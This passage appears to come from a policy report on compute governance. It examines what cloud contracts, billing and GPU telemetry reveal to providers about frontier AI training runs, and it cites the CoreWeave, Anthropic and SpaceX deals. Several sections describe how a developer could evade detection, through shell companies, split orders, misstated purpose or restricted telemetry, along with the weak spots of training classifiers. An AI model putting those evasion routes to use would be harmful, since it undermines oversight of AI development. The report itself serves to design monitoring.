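Leaving a contract early can be expensive for the customer. If Meta breaks its agreement and CoreWeave terminates it, Meta owes all the remaining fees on its orders, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the servers or renting them to someone else. The corresponding terms in OpenAI's agreement are partly redacted. A developer with Meta's terms would have a strong reason to use its cluster, although it could change what it uses the cluster for.

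### Why customers can't easily falsify an order

In the classification described earlier, Heim and colleagues rated orders and billing as very hard or impossible for a customer to disguise. Our example helps explain why. A developer that orders fewer chips than it needs will have to train more slowly. With 8,500 B200s, the 90-day run takes 180 days, and a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. If the developer instead orders 10% more than it needs, perhaps to hide a change in its plans, it pays an extra $240 million over four years.

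A provider knows from its own records how much hardware a developer is renting, because it buys the machines, installs them and sends the bills. A developer that wants to mislead its provider about the amount has to split the order among several providers or buy through somebody else.

A big customer can evidently bargain over what telemetry its provider collects, though it must still tell the provider how many chips it wants to rent. OpenAI's agreement limits the operating statistics that CoreWeave may collect to those related to CoreWeave's own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation. These statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, made seventeen months earlier, is looser. It allows CoreWeave to monitor Meta's use and compile performance data for its own business purposes, as long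 as the statistics don't identify Meta.

A customer's identity is easier to fake than the hardware it orders. In its agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI promises that it has identified itself accurately, but a shell company could make the same promise. OpenAI's affiliates (companies that it controls, that control it or that share its owner) can also place orders under the agreement. The agreement forbids OpenAI to resell the service without CoreWeave's consent, but the provider still has to find out whether a customer is following that rule.

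### The purpose of the order

A provider can ask what the computing power is for, and CoreWeave evidently has some idea. When it announced its first OpenAI contract in March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) said that the capacity was for both training and delivering models. In September, CoreWeave (2025) said that an expanded agreement would power the training of OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models", but the summary at the top of the same announcement refers to "training and deployment". Companies also write press releases to impress investors, so the announcement is not reliable evidence of how OpenAI meant to divide the capacity.

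The signed terms are much less specific. OpenAI may use the service for its "business operations" and those of its affiliates, including services to their own customers. Training a new model and running an old one both qualify, so OpenAI could switch the whole cluster from one to the other without breaking this term.

The agreement also replaces all earlier written or oral statements between the parties. If a customer on these terms told a salesperson that it wanted a cluster to serve its users, then trained a frontier model on it, the provider would probably have no grounds for complaint unless the order form restricted the use. Unlike a false statement about hardware, a false statement of purpose has no consequences for the customer.

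Egan and Heim suggest that providers could watch for high-level patterns of use that don't fit a customer's stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer that claims to be deploying a model. The stated purpose would then be more valuable, because the provider could compare it with the telemetry. But some customers would resist the monitoring, and OpenAI's contract already restricts it. Some providers also sell confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

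Contracts usually omit the rest of what a government might want to know. Neither the OpenAI nor the Meta agreement names a model, gives its size, describes the training data or contains a date on which a run will begin. CoreWeave doesn't need these facts to install the machines and send a bill. It knows when the cluster becomes available, but the developer might start its main run that week or spend the first six months on experiments. Asking for more detail would help only to a limited extent. Heim and colleagues observe that a provider can't currently verify what type of data a customer trained on, or whether it tested the model in a particular way, without direct access to the customer's code and data. OpenAI's terms deny CoreWeave that access unless the law requires it.

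### Secrecy and the provider's interests

The existence and terms of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI are confidential. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to file the terms with the SEC, although OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse. CoreWeave can tell its lenders who the customer is if they need to know, after giving OpenAI written notice. It can also disclose information when a court, a government body or the law requires it, but it must normally try to warn OpenAI first so that OpenAI can object.

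Under these terms, CoreWeave staff who saw an order that worried them would have no contractual right to tell a regulator about it unless a law required them to. The provider could therefore have an early signal of a frontier-scale run for months while the government had none. CoreWeave may, however, suspend the service to comply with a binding demand from a regulator that oversees it.

CoreWeave has little power to act on its own suspicions. It can't terminate OpenAI's agreement or its orders because OpenAI used the service unlawfully or broke the acceptable-use rules. Its only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the resulting third-party claims. The list of covered claims is blacked out, but the liability section shows that it includes unlawful use, with no limit on the amount. Under the stricter terms Meta accepted in 2023, breaking the acceptable-use rules is a breach of contract, and CoreWeave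 can terminate if Meta fails to remedy a material breach in time.

A provider also has commercial reasons not to question a large customer. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and one other customer for 15%. CoreWeave had borrowed billions of dollars against its contracts, so losing a customer of that size could have left it unable to repay its lenders. OpenAI agreed to become a shareholder in CoreWeave as part of their first deal. None of this shows that CoreWeave has ignored anything suspicious.

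The filed agreements suggest that the customers do much of the questioning. Meta vets its suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement mentions questionnaires that OpenAI may require CoreWeave to complete. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months, but the readable text contains no similar duty to give notice of a large training run.

CoreWeave has since become less dependent on any one customer. It says its largest customer's share of its future contracted revenue fell from 85% to no more than 35% during 2025. The shortage of accelerators should also strengthen a provider's position, since it could quickly find someone else to rent the chips. Even so, a provider earns nothing extra by asking what a customer plans to train, and a developer that disliked the question could take an order worth billions of dollars to a competitor that didn't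 ask.

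## How early a contract appears, compared with telemetry

Suppose a developer rents 17,000 connected B200s and immediately starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 90 days at a steady rate. The provider could learn of the run at different times from the negotiation, the contract or the machines' telemetry.

### One run, from first inquiry to finished model

| Time | Event | What the provider can know |
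|---|---|---|
| 160 days before | Negotiation begins | Roughly how many chips the developer wants |
| 100 days before | The two sides sign | The compute budget and the planned delivery date |
| 10 days before | The provider delivers the cluster | That the capacity exists and works |
| Day 0 | The first job starts | The first telemetry from the customer's work |
| Day 3 | The run continues | A projected total, from the rate so far |
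| Day 45 | The run reaches 5×10^25 FLOP | That the customer has used 50% of a 10^26 threshold |
| Day 72 | The run reaches 8×10^25 FLOP | That the customer has used 80% of it |
| Day 90 | The run ends | The final total |

The table's dates before the start are partly guesses, though the later ones follow from simple arithmetic. The table allows 90 days between signature and delivery because CoreWeave takes three months to install machines. It also allows ten days for the developer's own tests and two months for negotiation, though providers don't publish how long they negotiate.

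The contract therefore has a lead time of 100 days in this example, while telemetry has none. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a running count of chip-hours reaches the 50% and 80% levels. By the first warning, the developer has used about $225 million of computing at AWS's list price, and by the second about $360 million. Only 18 days of training remain after the second warning, which is too late for a government that wants to vet the customer before training starts.

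The warning dates also depend on how the provider converts chip-hours into FLOP. The dates in the table are for a provider that knows the chips run at 34% of their peak rate. A provider that cautiously counted every chip-hour at the peak rate would reach the two warning levels on days 15 and 24. But it would also record almost 3×10^26 FLOP by the end of the run, three times the true figure, and would flag customers whose runs stayed well below the threshold.

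If the developer spends its first 90 days on experiments at the same rate, the count reaches 50% about 45 days before the main run starts and 100% on the day it starts. The warning comes early only because the count includes the experiments as well as the run.

On the day a customer signs a fixed reservation, the provider can calculate when the customer could first reach each level. The running count is more useful for customers who buy capacity as they go.

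Projecting total compute from telemetry is much faster than waiting for the total to build up. After three days the cluster has done about 3.4×10^24 FLOP, so the provider can calculate that the customer will pass 10^26 in about three months if it continues. But a ten-day job looks the same for its first three days. The contract shows how long the customer can continue, so combining it with telemetry improves the projection. The provider also has to distinguish training from other heavy workloads, which classifiers do imperfectly.

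A warning on day 3 still leaves 87 days before the model is finished. If a law only requires the developer to notify a regulator during training, or to test the model before release, that is probably enough time, and the contract's extra hundred days add little. The contract matters more for checks that have to happen before the customer gets the chips, such as finding out who owns the customer.

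### Lead times in actual deals

The companies seldom publish when they signed, so the table uses the announcement date, which understates how early the provider's staff knew. Five of the six deals belong to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to describe its suppliers in the registration statement (Form S-1) for its public offering in 2026.

| Customer and supplier | Announced | Stated size | Due to start | Interval |
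|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and CoreWeave | 10 March 2025 | Up to $11.9 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic and Google | October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | Over 1 gigawatt online by the end of 2026 | Up to 14 months |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 18 November 2025 | $30 billion | Minimum payments from November 2026 | About 12 months |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | 6 April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts | From 2027 | About 9 months or more |
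| Anthropic and Amazon | 20 April 2026 | Over $100 billion; up to 5 gigawatts | Commitment from May 2026; delivery dates unknown | Unknown for most of the capacity |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | 6 May 2026 | Over 220,000 GPUs | Within the month | About a month or less |

CoreWeave announced the value of the OpenAI contract but not when the capacity would be ready. TipRanks' *CoreWeave rallies as details of OpenAI deal emerge* reports that OpenAI's commitment runs through October 2030, and Converge Digest's *CoreWeave secures $11.9 billion OpenAI deal ahead of IPO* describes a five-year contract. A five-year term ending then would start around October 2025, seven months after the announcement, but the companies may have measured the term differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the contract complemented deals with Microsoft and Oracle, so CoreWeave's sales staff knew about only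 part of OpenAI's capacity.

The first Google row comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the dates of the next three announcements, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the sizes of the Amazon and Broadcom deals. The Broadcom figure is uncertain because daily.dev's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, which summarizes an Anthropic post, puts it at 5 gigawatts.

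The start date in the Microsoft row comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It is the date from which Anthropic owes minimum payments. Anthropic may have started using some of Microsoft's capacity before then.

Anthropic describes a similar interval. It attributes an improvement in its revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That interval is four to five times the 100 days in the worked example. CoreWeave's three months covers only installing the machines, but a gigawatt of new capacity may also need new buildings and power connections.

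The SpaceX deal was much quicker because the data centre already existed. xAI had built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own use before SpaceX acquired the company. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it connected the site to its other data centres. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but they grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

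SpaceX said it entered the agreements in May 2026, and Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May, so at most six days passed between signing and announcement. A regulator that learned of the contract on the day of signing would have had about a month before the GPUs were available. Anthropic also says it buys short-term computing, at a higher price, whenever demand exceeds what it has reserved. A developer in a hurry could do the same for a training run if a provider had a suitable cluster free.

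Colossus 1 also shows that a very large order does not prove a very large training run. If all 220,000 GPUs were H100s running at 34% utilisation on one job, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 16 days. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes a statement from Anthropic that the capacity was for its paying subscribers, and Anthropic raised its usage limits the same day. The deal could still have helped Anthropic train a model, because moving subscribers' requests to Colossus 1 would free other machines for training.

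The announcements and reported contract terms don't name any model that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on this capacity. The only model publicly tied to a site in these deals is Grok 5, which belongs to the capacity provider, SpaceX. SpaceX wrote in its S-1, as quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, a second data centre where Anthropic was also renting capacity. Someone who knew only that a frontier model was being trained there could have wrongly attributed it to Anthropic.

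### Who finds out, and when

The provider's sales staff are the first to learn who the customer is, but other firms may know earlier that somebody will need the capacity. CoreWeave leased 200 megawatts from the bitcoin miner Core Scientific in June 2024, nine months before it announced the OpenAI contract. By February 2025 it had increased the total to about 590 megawatts across six sites, according to The Block's *CoreWeave agrees to infrastructure deal worth up to $11.9 billion with OpenAI*. The article does not connect these sites to OpenAI. A landlord can learn how much power a provider wants without learning which AI developer will use it.

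Chip suppliers learn about large orders at least as early as the delivery schedule requires. Sometimes they also know which developer an order is for, because they deal with it directly. Broadcom leases TPU-based equipment to Anthropic for about $161 billion in rent, and AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with hardware from 2027. Someone at each supplier knows roughly how much capacity Anthropic expects to have next year.

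Investors usually learn later and in less detail. Suppliers report their remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. A jump in this figure suggests that a customer signed a large contract during the quarter, but the figure combines all customers, and investors can't tell from it when a training run will start. If either side can cancel a contract on short notice without a penalty, the supplier generally counts only the revenue due before the contract could end.

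The SEC also requires companies to file certain material contracts. It exempts most contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but not those on which a company's business is "substantially dependent". CoreWeave filed its OpenAI agreement with parts blacked out, whereas SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, reports that when the SEC's staff asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that it could easily find other users for the chips and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The short notice period also made the agreements a weaker guide to Anthropic's future capacity.

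The public learned the terms piece by piece:

| Date in 2026 | Source of the information | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs; no price or length |
| 20 May | SpaceX's S-1 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs at two sites; no notice in the first three months |
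| 29 September | Reuters, from Anthropic's draft prospectus | Up to $84.5 billion in total |
| 26 October | Anthropic's public S-1 | Up to $120.5 billion in total; about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December |

When SpaceX published the price in May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. The maximum had almost tripled by October because the companies had signed and amended several agreements. SpaceX's quarterly reports for the period did not name Anthropic and referred only to a "Customer B".

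Customer B accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, or about $1.7 billion a month. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic was paying about a third more than the full monthly fee in the June prospectus before its own S-1 made the larger deal public. Reuters first reported a higher total on 29 September, the day before the quarter ended. Anthropic was probably using some of the additional capacity before outsiders could read about it, so the public filings gave little or no advance notice of the expansion.

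It is also difficult to estimate the number of chips from the dollar amount. The June terms come to about $5.30 per GPU-hour, and at that price $3.1 billion a month would pay for roughly 800,000 GPUs. But newer chips cost more, so the actual number could be much lower. SpaceX's sales staff know how many GPUs Anthropic is renting.

A supplier may disclose a contract's value years after announcing the contract. CoreWeave's contract to sell Nvidia its unused capacity became public in April 2023, but CoreWeave disclosed the value only in September 2025, as Bloomberg reported.

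Filings are still useful for checking what a company has said elsewhere. Anthropic's announcement of the SpaceX deal gave no price or length, and the later filings gave both. But a regulator that wanted to know about a training run in advance would have to get the information from the provider or the developer, since neither has to publish every change to an order immediately.

### Delays, cancellations and changed terms

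A signed contract gives a planned delivery date, which the provider may miss. The Block cites a Financial Times report from March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped some of its commitments to CoreWeave because of "delivery issues and missed deadlines". A regulator that had recorded those commitments when they were signed would have overestimated Microsoft's future capacity.

Some of Anthropic's contracts cover data centres that the supplier has yet to secure. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $41.3 billion with Lambda, a GPU cloud, but either company can end $34.9 billion of this, around 85%, if Lambda doesn't obtain the lease on a facility in time. Anthropic can also leave its contract with the provider Nscale if Nscale misses certain delivery targets, and it can cancel the parts of its Microsoft commitment that Microsoft fails to deliver.

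Anthropic also warns investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. These delays could affect several providers at once if they depend on the same chips or local grid. Anthropic's total capacity would then be lower than its contracts suggest, and no single provider could see the full shortfall.

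The supplier may also want its chips back. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the Colossus agreement in May as a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period afterwards, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), he told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the capacity itself "if compute gets super tight". A developer on those terms could lose the cluster partway through a long project, although a 90-day run could finish if it began as soon as notice was given.

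The October terms are firmer because neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic can rely on the capacity until at least April 2027. A regulator working from the June prospectus would have expected that either side could leave by November 2026. Regulators therefore can't predict when a customer will have its chips from the original contract date alone. The provider would also have to report amendments, cancellations and actual delivery dates, all of which it already records to bill correctly.

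Most of Anthropic's commitments are less flexible than the SpaceX deal. According to CNA, about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Such contracts make Anthropic more likely to take the capacity if the supplier delivers it, but they don't help predict when Anthropic will use it for training.

### Notice of capacity and notice of a run

The worked example had a single run, which started as soon as the cluster was ready. A developer that rents 17,000 B200s for four years could complete sixteen such runs one after another. The contract would precede the first by 100 days, the fourth by about a year and the sixteenth by almost four years. But when the developer signs, it probably has no idea what the sixteenth model will be, or whether it will train one at all.

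A multi-year contract gives early notice of capacity but not of each new run, because the developer can assign the machines to another job without signing anything further. Telemetry gives no advance notice, but it can show the provider that a new job has started, so it is the better signal of runs after the first. If the contract restricts telemetry, the provider may learn of the first cluster months in advance but still miss every run on it.

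Anthropic's spending shows how large this gap can be. The company manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and doesn't disclose how it divides the machines between training, research and customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use. At AWS's list price for B200s, that would pay for thirteen runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for one much larger run and thousands of experiments, and the contracts would look the same in either case.

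Longer commitments reveal less about particular training runs. In November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expected to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, and only $70.7 billion was due within a year. The obligations after 2030 are very early evidence that Anthropic intends to have a lot of computing power in that decade, but they could hardly help a regulator decide which week to contact the company about a new model.

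New orders from an established developer still add some information. If a developer that has never had more than 20,000 connected chips orders 200,000, it can soon attempt a run about ten times as large in the same time. Egan and Heim propose that providers reassess a customer when a contract change first takes it over the threshold, and treat a request for far more computing than current frontier models need as a possible sign of high risk. But the first check applies only once, and an order of 17,000 more B200s for Anthropic would hardly stand out under the second, since it would be less than a tenth of the number of GPUs at Colossus 1.

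A provider learns most from a contract when the customer is buying on this scale for the first time. Suppose a company with a few hundred GPUs orders the 17,000 B200s. Before the order, it could not have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in any reasonable time, and 100 days later it can begin one. The likely start date is also easier to guess, because at $4 per chip-hour the company will pay $1.6 million a day whether or not it uses the cluster, and it may have no other use for the machines. The provider would still have to ask whether the company plans to serve someone else's model instead, but it could ask before handing over the chips, and a government might never have heard of the company.

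## What a contract cannot show about the work that is run

Suppose a company rents 17,000 connected B200s and tells its provider nothing about its plans. The provider can calculate from the contract that the company could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The provider has to ask the company or measure what the machines are doing to find out whether they are used for such a run.

### Compute accounting

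Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. Their term for a compute budget that a provider works out from a contract is a "theoretical estimate". For an empirical estimate, the provider replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements, such as how busy the cores of each chip were. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of any one job, because the provider can't tell from the total how many jobs the customer ran.

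A customer could use the same machines for one training run, several smaller ones, or deploying a finished model. With 17,000 B200s for 90 days, it could train one model with 10^26 FLOP. It could also train ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, either one after another on the whole cluster for nine days each, or all at once on a tenth of the cluster each. If it served users instead, a model with 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) would need about 200 billion operations to process one token (a fragment of a word), so 10^26 FLOP would cover around 500 trillion tokens. The real number would be lower because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when serving users than in training.

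The three uses have different legal consequences, but the provider would hold the same contract for each. The single run would meet the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order of 2023. None of the ten smaller runs would, though each would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. A company that only served an existing model would not have trained anything.

The type of chip doesn't show whether an order is for training or inference either. Anthropic says it both trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. Anthropic's engineers may know that an order for TPUs is mostly for inference, but a provider can't tell that from the chip type alone.

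### How developers divide their computing

Developers rarely publish how much of their computing power goes to each use. Most of the evidence comes from financial documents and estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Epoch AI's most detailed estimate is for OpenAI in 2024, when OpenAI owned hardly any AI hardware and rented from cloud companies. Journalists had seen investor documents that put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The research figure was only part of the cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Training and research together then came to about $5 billion of a total of $6.8 billion.

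Epoch AI then estimated that OpenAI had spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released or announced, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That was a tenth of the R&D spending and 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough because the documents dated from September 2024 and so included a forecast for the end of the year, and because they presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

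The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is a good test of what someone can infer from capacity. Epoch AI based it on the cluster because it had better evidence about that than about the FLOP. Using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other sources, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 34% utilisation, those ranges imply between 1×10^26 and 4.8×10^26 FLOP. Microsoft knew the number of chips from its own records. But unless it learned the run's start and end dates from OpenAI or from telemetry, the range of possible run lengths would still have left it uncertain about the FLOP by almost a factor of two.

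Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these costs with the estimated training costs of the models each company had released. They estimated that final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the company's video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

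A provider could overestimate the size of MiniMax's training runs from its orders. MiniMax rents all its R&D computing, and spent $141 million on it over four quarters. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 70 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. A provider that supplied all of it would calculate a compute budget of about 8.5×10^25 FLOP, close to the old US threshold. But the final runs of all the models MiniMax released in 2025 together cost less than a quarter of that $141 million.

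The split between R&D and inference can vary between companies and from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after devoting about three quarters to R&D in 2024. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's public filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier.

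| Developer | Period | Inference for customers, share of all computing | Final training runs, share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 26% | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Unknown | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Unknown | 22.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | Unknown |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | Unknown |

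The remaining two thirds of Anthropic's computing did not all go to training, because it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. An accountant would count an engineer's use of Claude as R&D, even though the machines are running a model to answer requests rather than training one.

The percentages are also shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve more failed jobs and waiting, while developers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

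Reinforcement learning makes the accounting harder still. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Most of the computing is inference, used to produce the attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, their main text assumes 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%, so they seem unsure. At 10% utilisation, our cluster of 17,000 B200s would perform only 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. OpenAI trained its "o-series" reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI could say only that this extra training took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the underlying models.

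Final training runs made up 7% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. At that share, they would take up about 100 days of the four-year order in our earlier example, enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP, although the full compute budget would allow sixteen. But the 7% is an average across the company. A developer with several clusters would probably keep the best-connected one for its largest runs and use the others for experiments and customers, so the share on any one cluster could be far higher than 7%, or zero.

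A developer that rents more computing does not always train a bigger model. OpenAI's R&D spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimated that the final run of GPT-5 used less computing than that of GPT-4.5. Someone who had seen only the contracts would have predicted a larger run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training, the further training that a model receives after its initial run.

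One could infer very little about the size of OpenAI's next model from its total capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that capacity at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, enough for about 45 training runs of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days.

### What telemetry adds

In inference, a chip runs a forward pass, the calculation that turns a model's input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The software then updates the parameters. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks, so measurements taken during the run follow a regular pattern.

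Heim and colleagues expect a frontier-scale training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at fairly constant utilisation. The accelerators would exchange data in patterns that reflect how the developer has divided up the model, but would communicate little with the internet. A cluster that serves users receives requests and sends answers all day. Some providers meter and bill for data entering or leaving a cluster, so their billing records may give them a clue about which kind of work is running, even if a contract limits other telemetry.

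Traffic inside the cluster is also the best way to tell one large run from ten small ones. Machines that keep exchanging data are probably working on the same job, even if the provider doesn't know what the job is. Power draw is less helpful for this. It rises when a chip is working, but not in proportion to the number of operations it performs, so a provider would need to calibrate it for each type of machine.

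Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on measurements of their own workloads, and some of the data is public. Classifying workloads reliably from these measurements is harder. The 95% accuracy that Heim and colleagues cite is for distinguishing model architectures, not training from inference, in the MIT Supercloud dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. They worry that the test data is unrealistically uniform and that the patterns will change as developers adopt new model designs and training methods. A provider would have to keep retraining its classifier, and the newest frontier runs would least resemble the examples it was trained on.

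In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether basic GPU measurements can distinguish training from other work, such as inference. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They then trained a classifier to identify whether each 30-second stretch was training. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. Taking the measurements does not slow the chips or expose the customer's code, data or model.

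When the classifier was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% every time. This partly addresses the worry about narrow test data, because a provider might be able to start using the classifier on a new chip without first collecting a full set of examples.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power caused by the parameter update, which is limited by memory speed. Accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256 readings, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

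A probe is useful if nobody can trust the chip's own readings. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust. A cloud provider is better placed because it owns the machines and the building, but some customers rent whole machines and control nearly all the software on them.

Neither result comes from conditions close to a frontier-scale run. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU and models of up to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp also arranged their training jobs so that every recording contained at least one complete update. A larger job might take more than five seconds per update, and the provider would then need longer recordings. Scale could also help the provider, because a large cluster produces traffic between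 machines that a single GPU does not.

The choice of training jobs is a bigger problem. Rahman and Tajdari divide their 446 ordinary training runs into four categories, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three ways of training a model on existing text, but none of these is reinforcement learning. A developer that spends weeks on reinforcement learning will have many chips generating attempts at tasks, and classifiers tested on ordinary training may not label those chips correctly.

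The label "training" is also too broad to identify frontier-scale runs. In both papers, the term includes fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra data, and thousands of customers fine-tune models. A provider looking for frontier-scale runs has to consider the label together with how many chips the job uses and how long it lasts.

The 3.06% error rate applies to each half-minute recording. A GPU produces 2,880 of these a day, so a chip that did only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms daily. If the errors were random, the provider could take the majority verdict for the day and would almost never be wrong. But if one kind of inference always resembles training, a longer recording won't help. A provider would need to know how often the classifier misjudges a whole customer, which neither paper measured.

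Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the stretches their classifier flagged were training. This figure depends on how common training was in their data, where it made up just over half of the stretches. Frontier-scale training is very rare among a cloud provider's customers, so if the same classifier were used there, a much larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

### A hypothetical provider with 10,000 customers

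In this invented example, a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 have rented enough connected capacity for a frontier-scale run. Only 12 of those 100 are training at that scale. The provider's classifier flags 95% of customers training at frontier scale and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Method | Customers flagged correctly | Customers flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
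| Contract size alone | 12 | 88 | 12% |
| Classifier on all 10,000 customers | 11.4 | 499.4 | 2% |
| Classifier on the 100 with enough capacity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 72% |

A provider that relied on contract size alone would be wrong about 88 of the 100 customers it flagged. Running the classifier on every customer would be worse, because its 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 500 of nearly 10,000 customers. The provider does best by using contract size to select customers and then checking them with telemetry, which makes 72% of its flags correct. The classifier alone could match that only if it wrongly flagged one customer in 2,270 instead of one in 20.

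A better classifier raises the share of flags that are correct, but that share is still much lower when all customers are screened. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates held for whole customers, 82% of the flags would be correct among the 100, but only 4% among all 10,000.

The 72% figure is probably optimistic. It assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often with every kind of customer, but the 88 large customers who are not training at frontier scale are likely to be the hardest to judge. Many will be AI developers running large experiments, medium-sized training runs or reinforcement learning. If the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of them, only 30% of its flags would be correct. But the estimate of 500 false alarms among all customers is probably too high, because even a crude classifier can rule out a customer with eight GPUs.

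The case for using the contract is somewhat weaker once the machines are running, because a provider can then filter customers by capacity using its list of which machines are assigned to whom. The contract is valuable as a filter mainly because the provider can apply it earlier, which leaves time to check the 100 customers and prepare to classify their work.

The filter can also be too narrow. If the provider counts only customers that could finish the run in 90 days, it will miss one that is willing to take 180 days on half as many chips. Halving the capacity requirement would include that customer, but also others that aren't planning such a run. In the example, all twelve frontier developers pass the filter because each rents everything it needs from this one provider under its own name, which real developers may not do.

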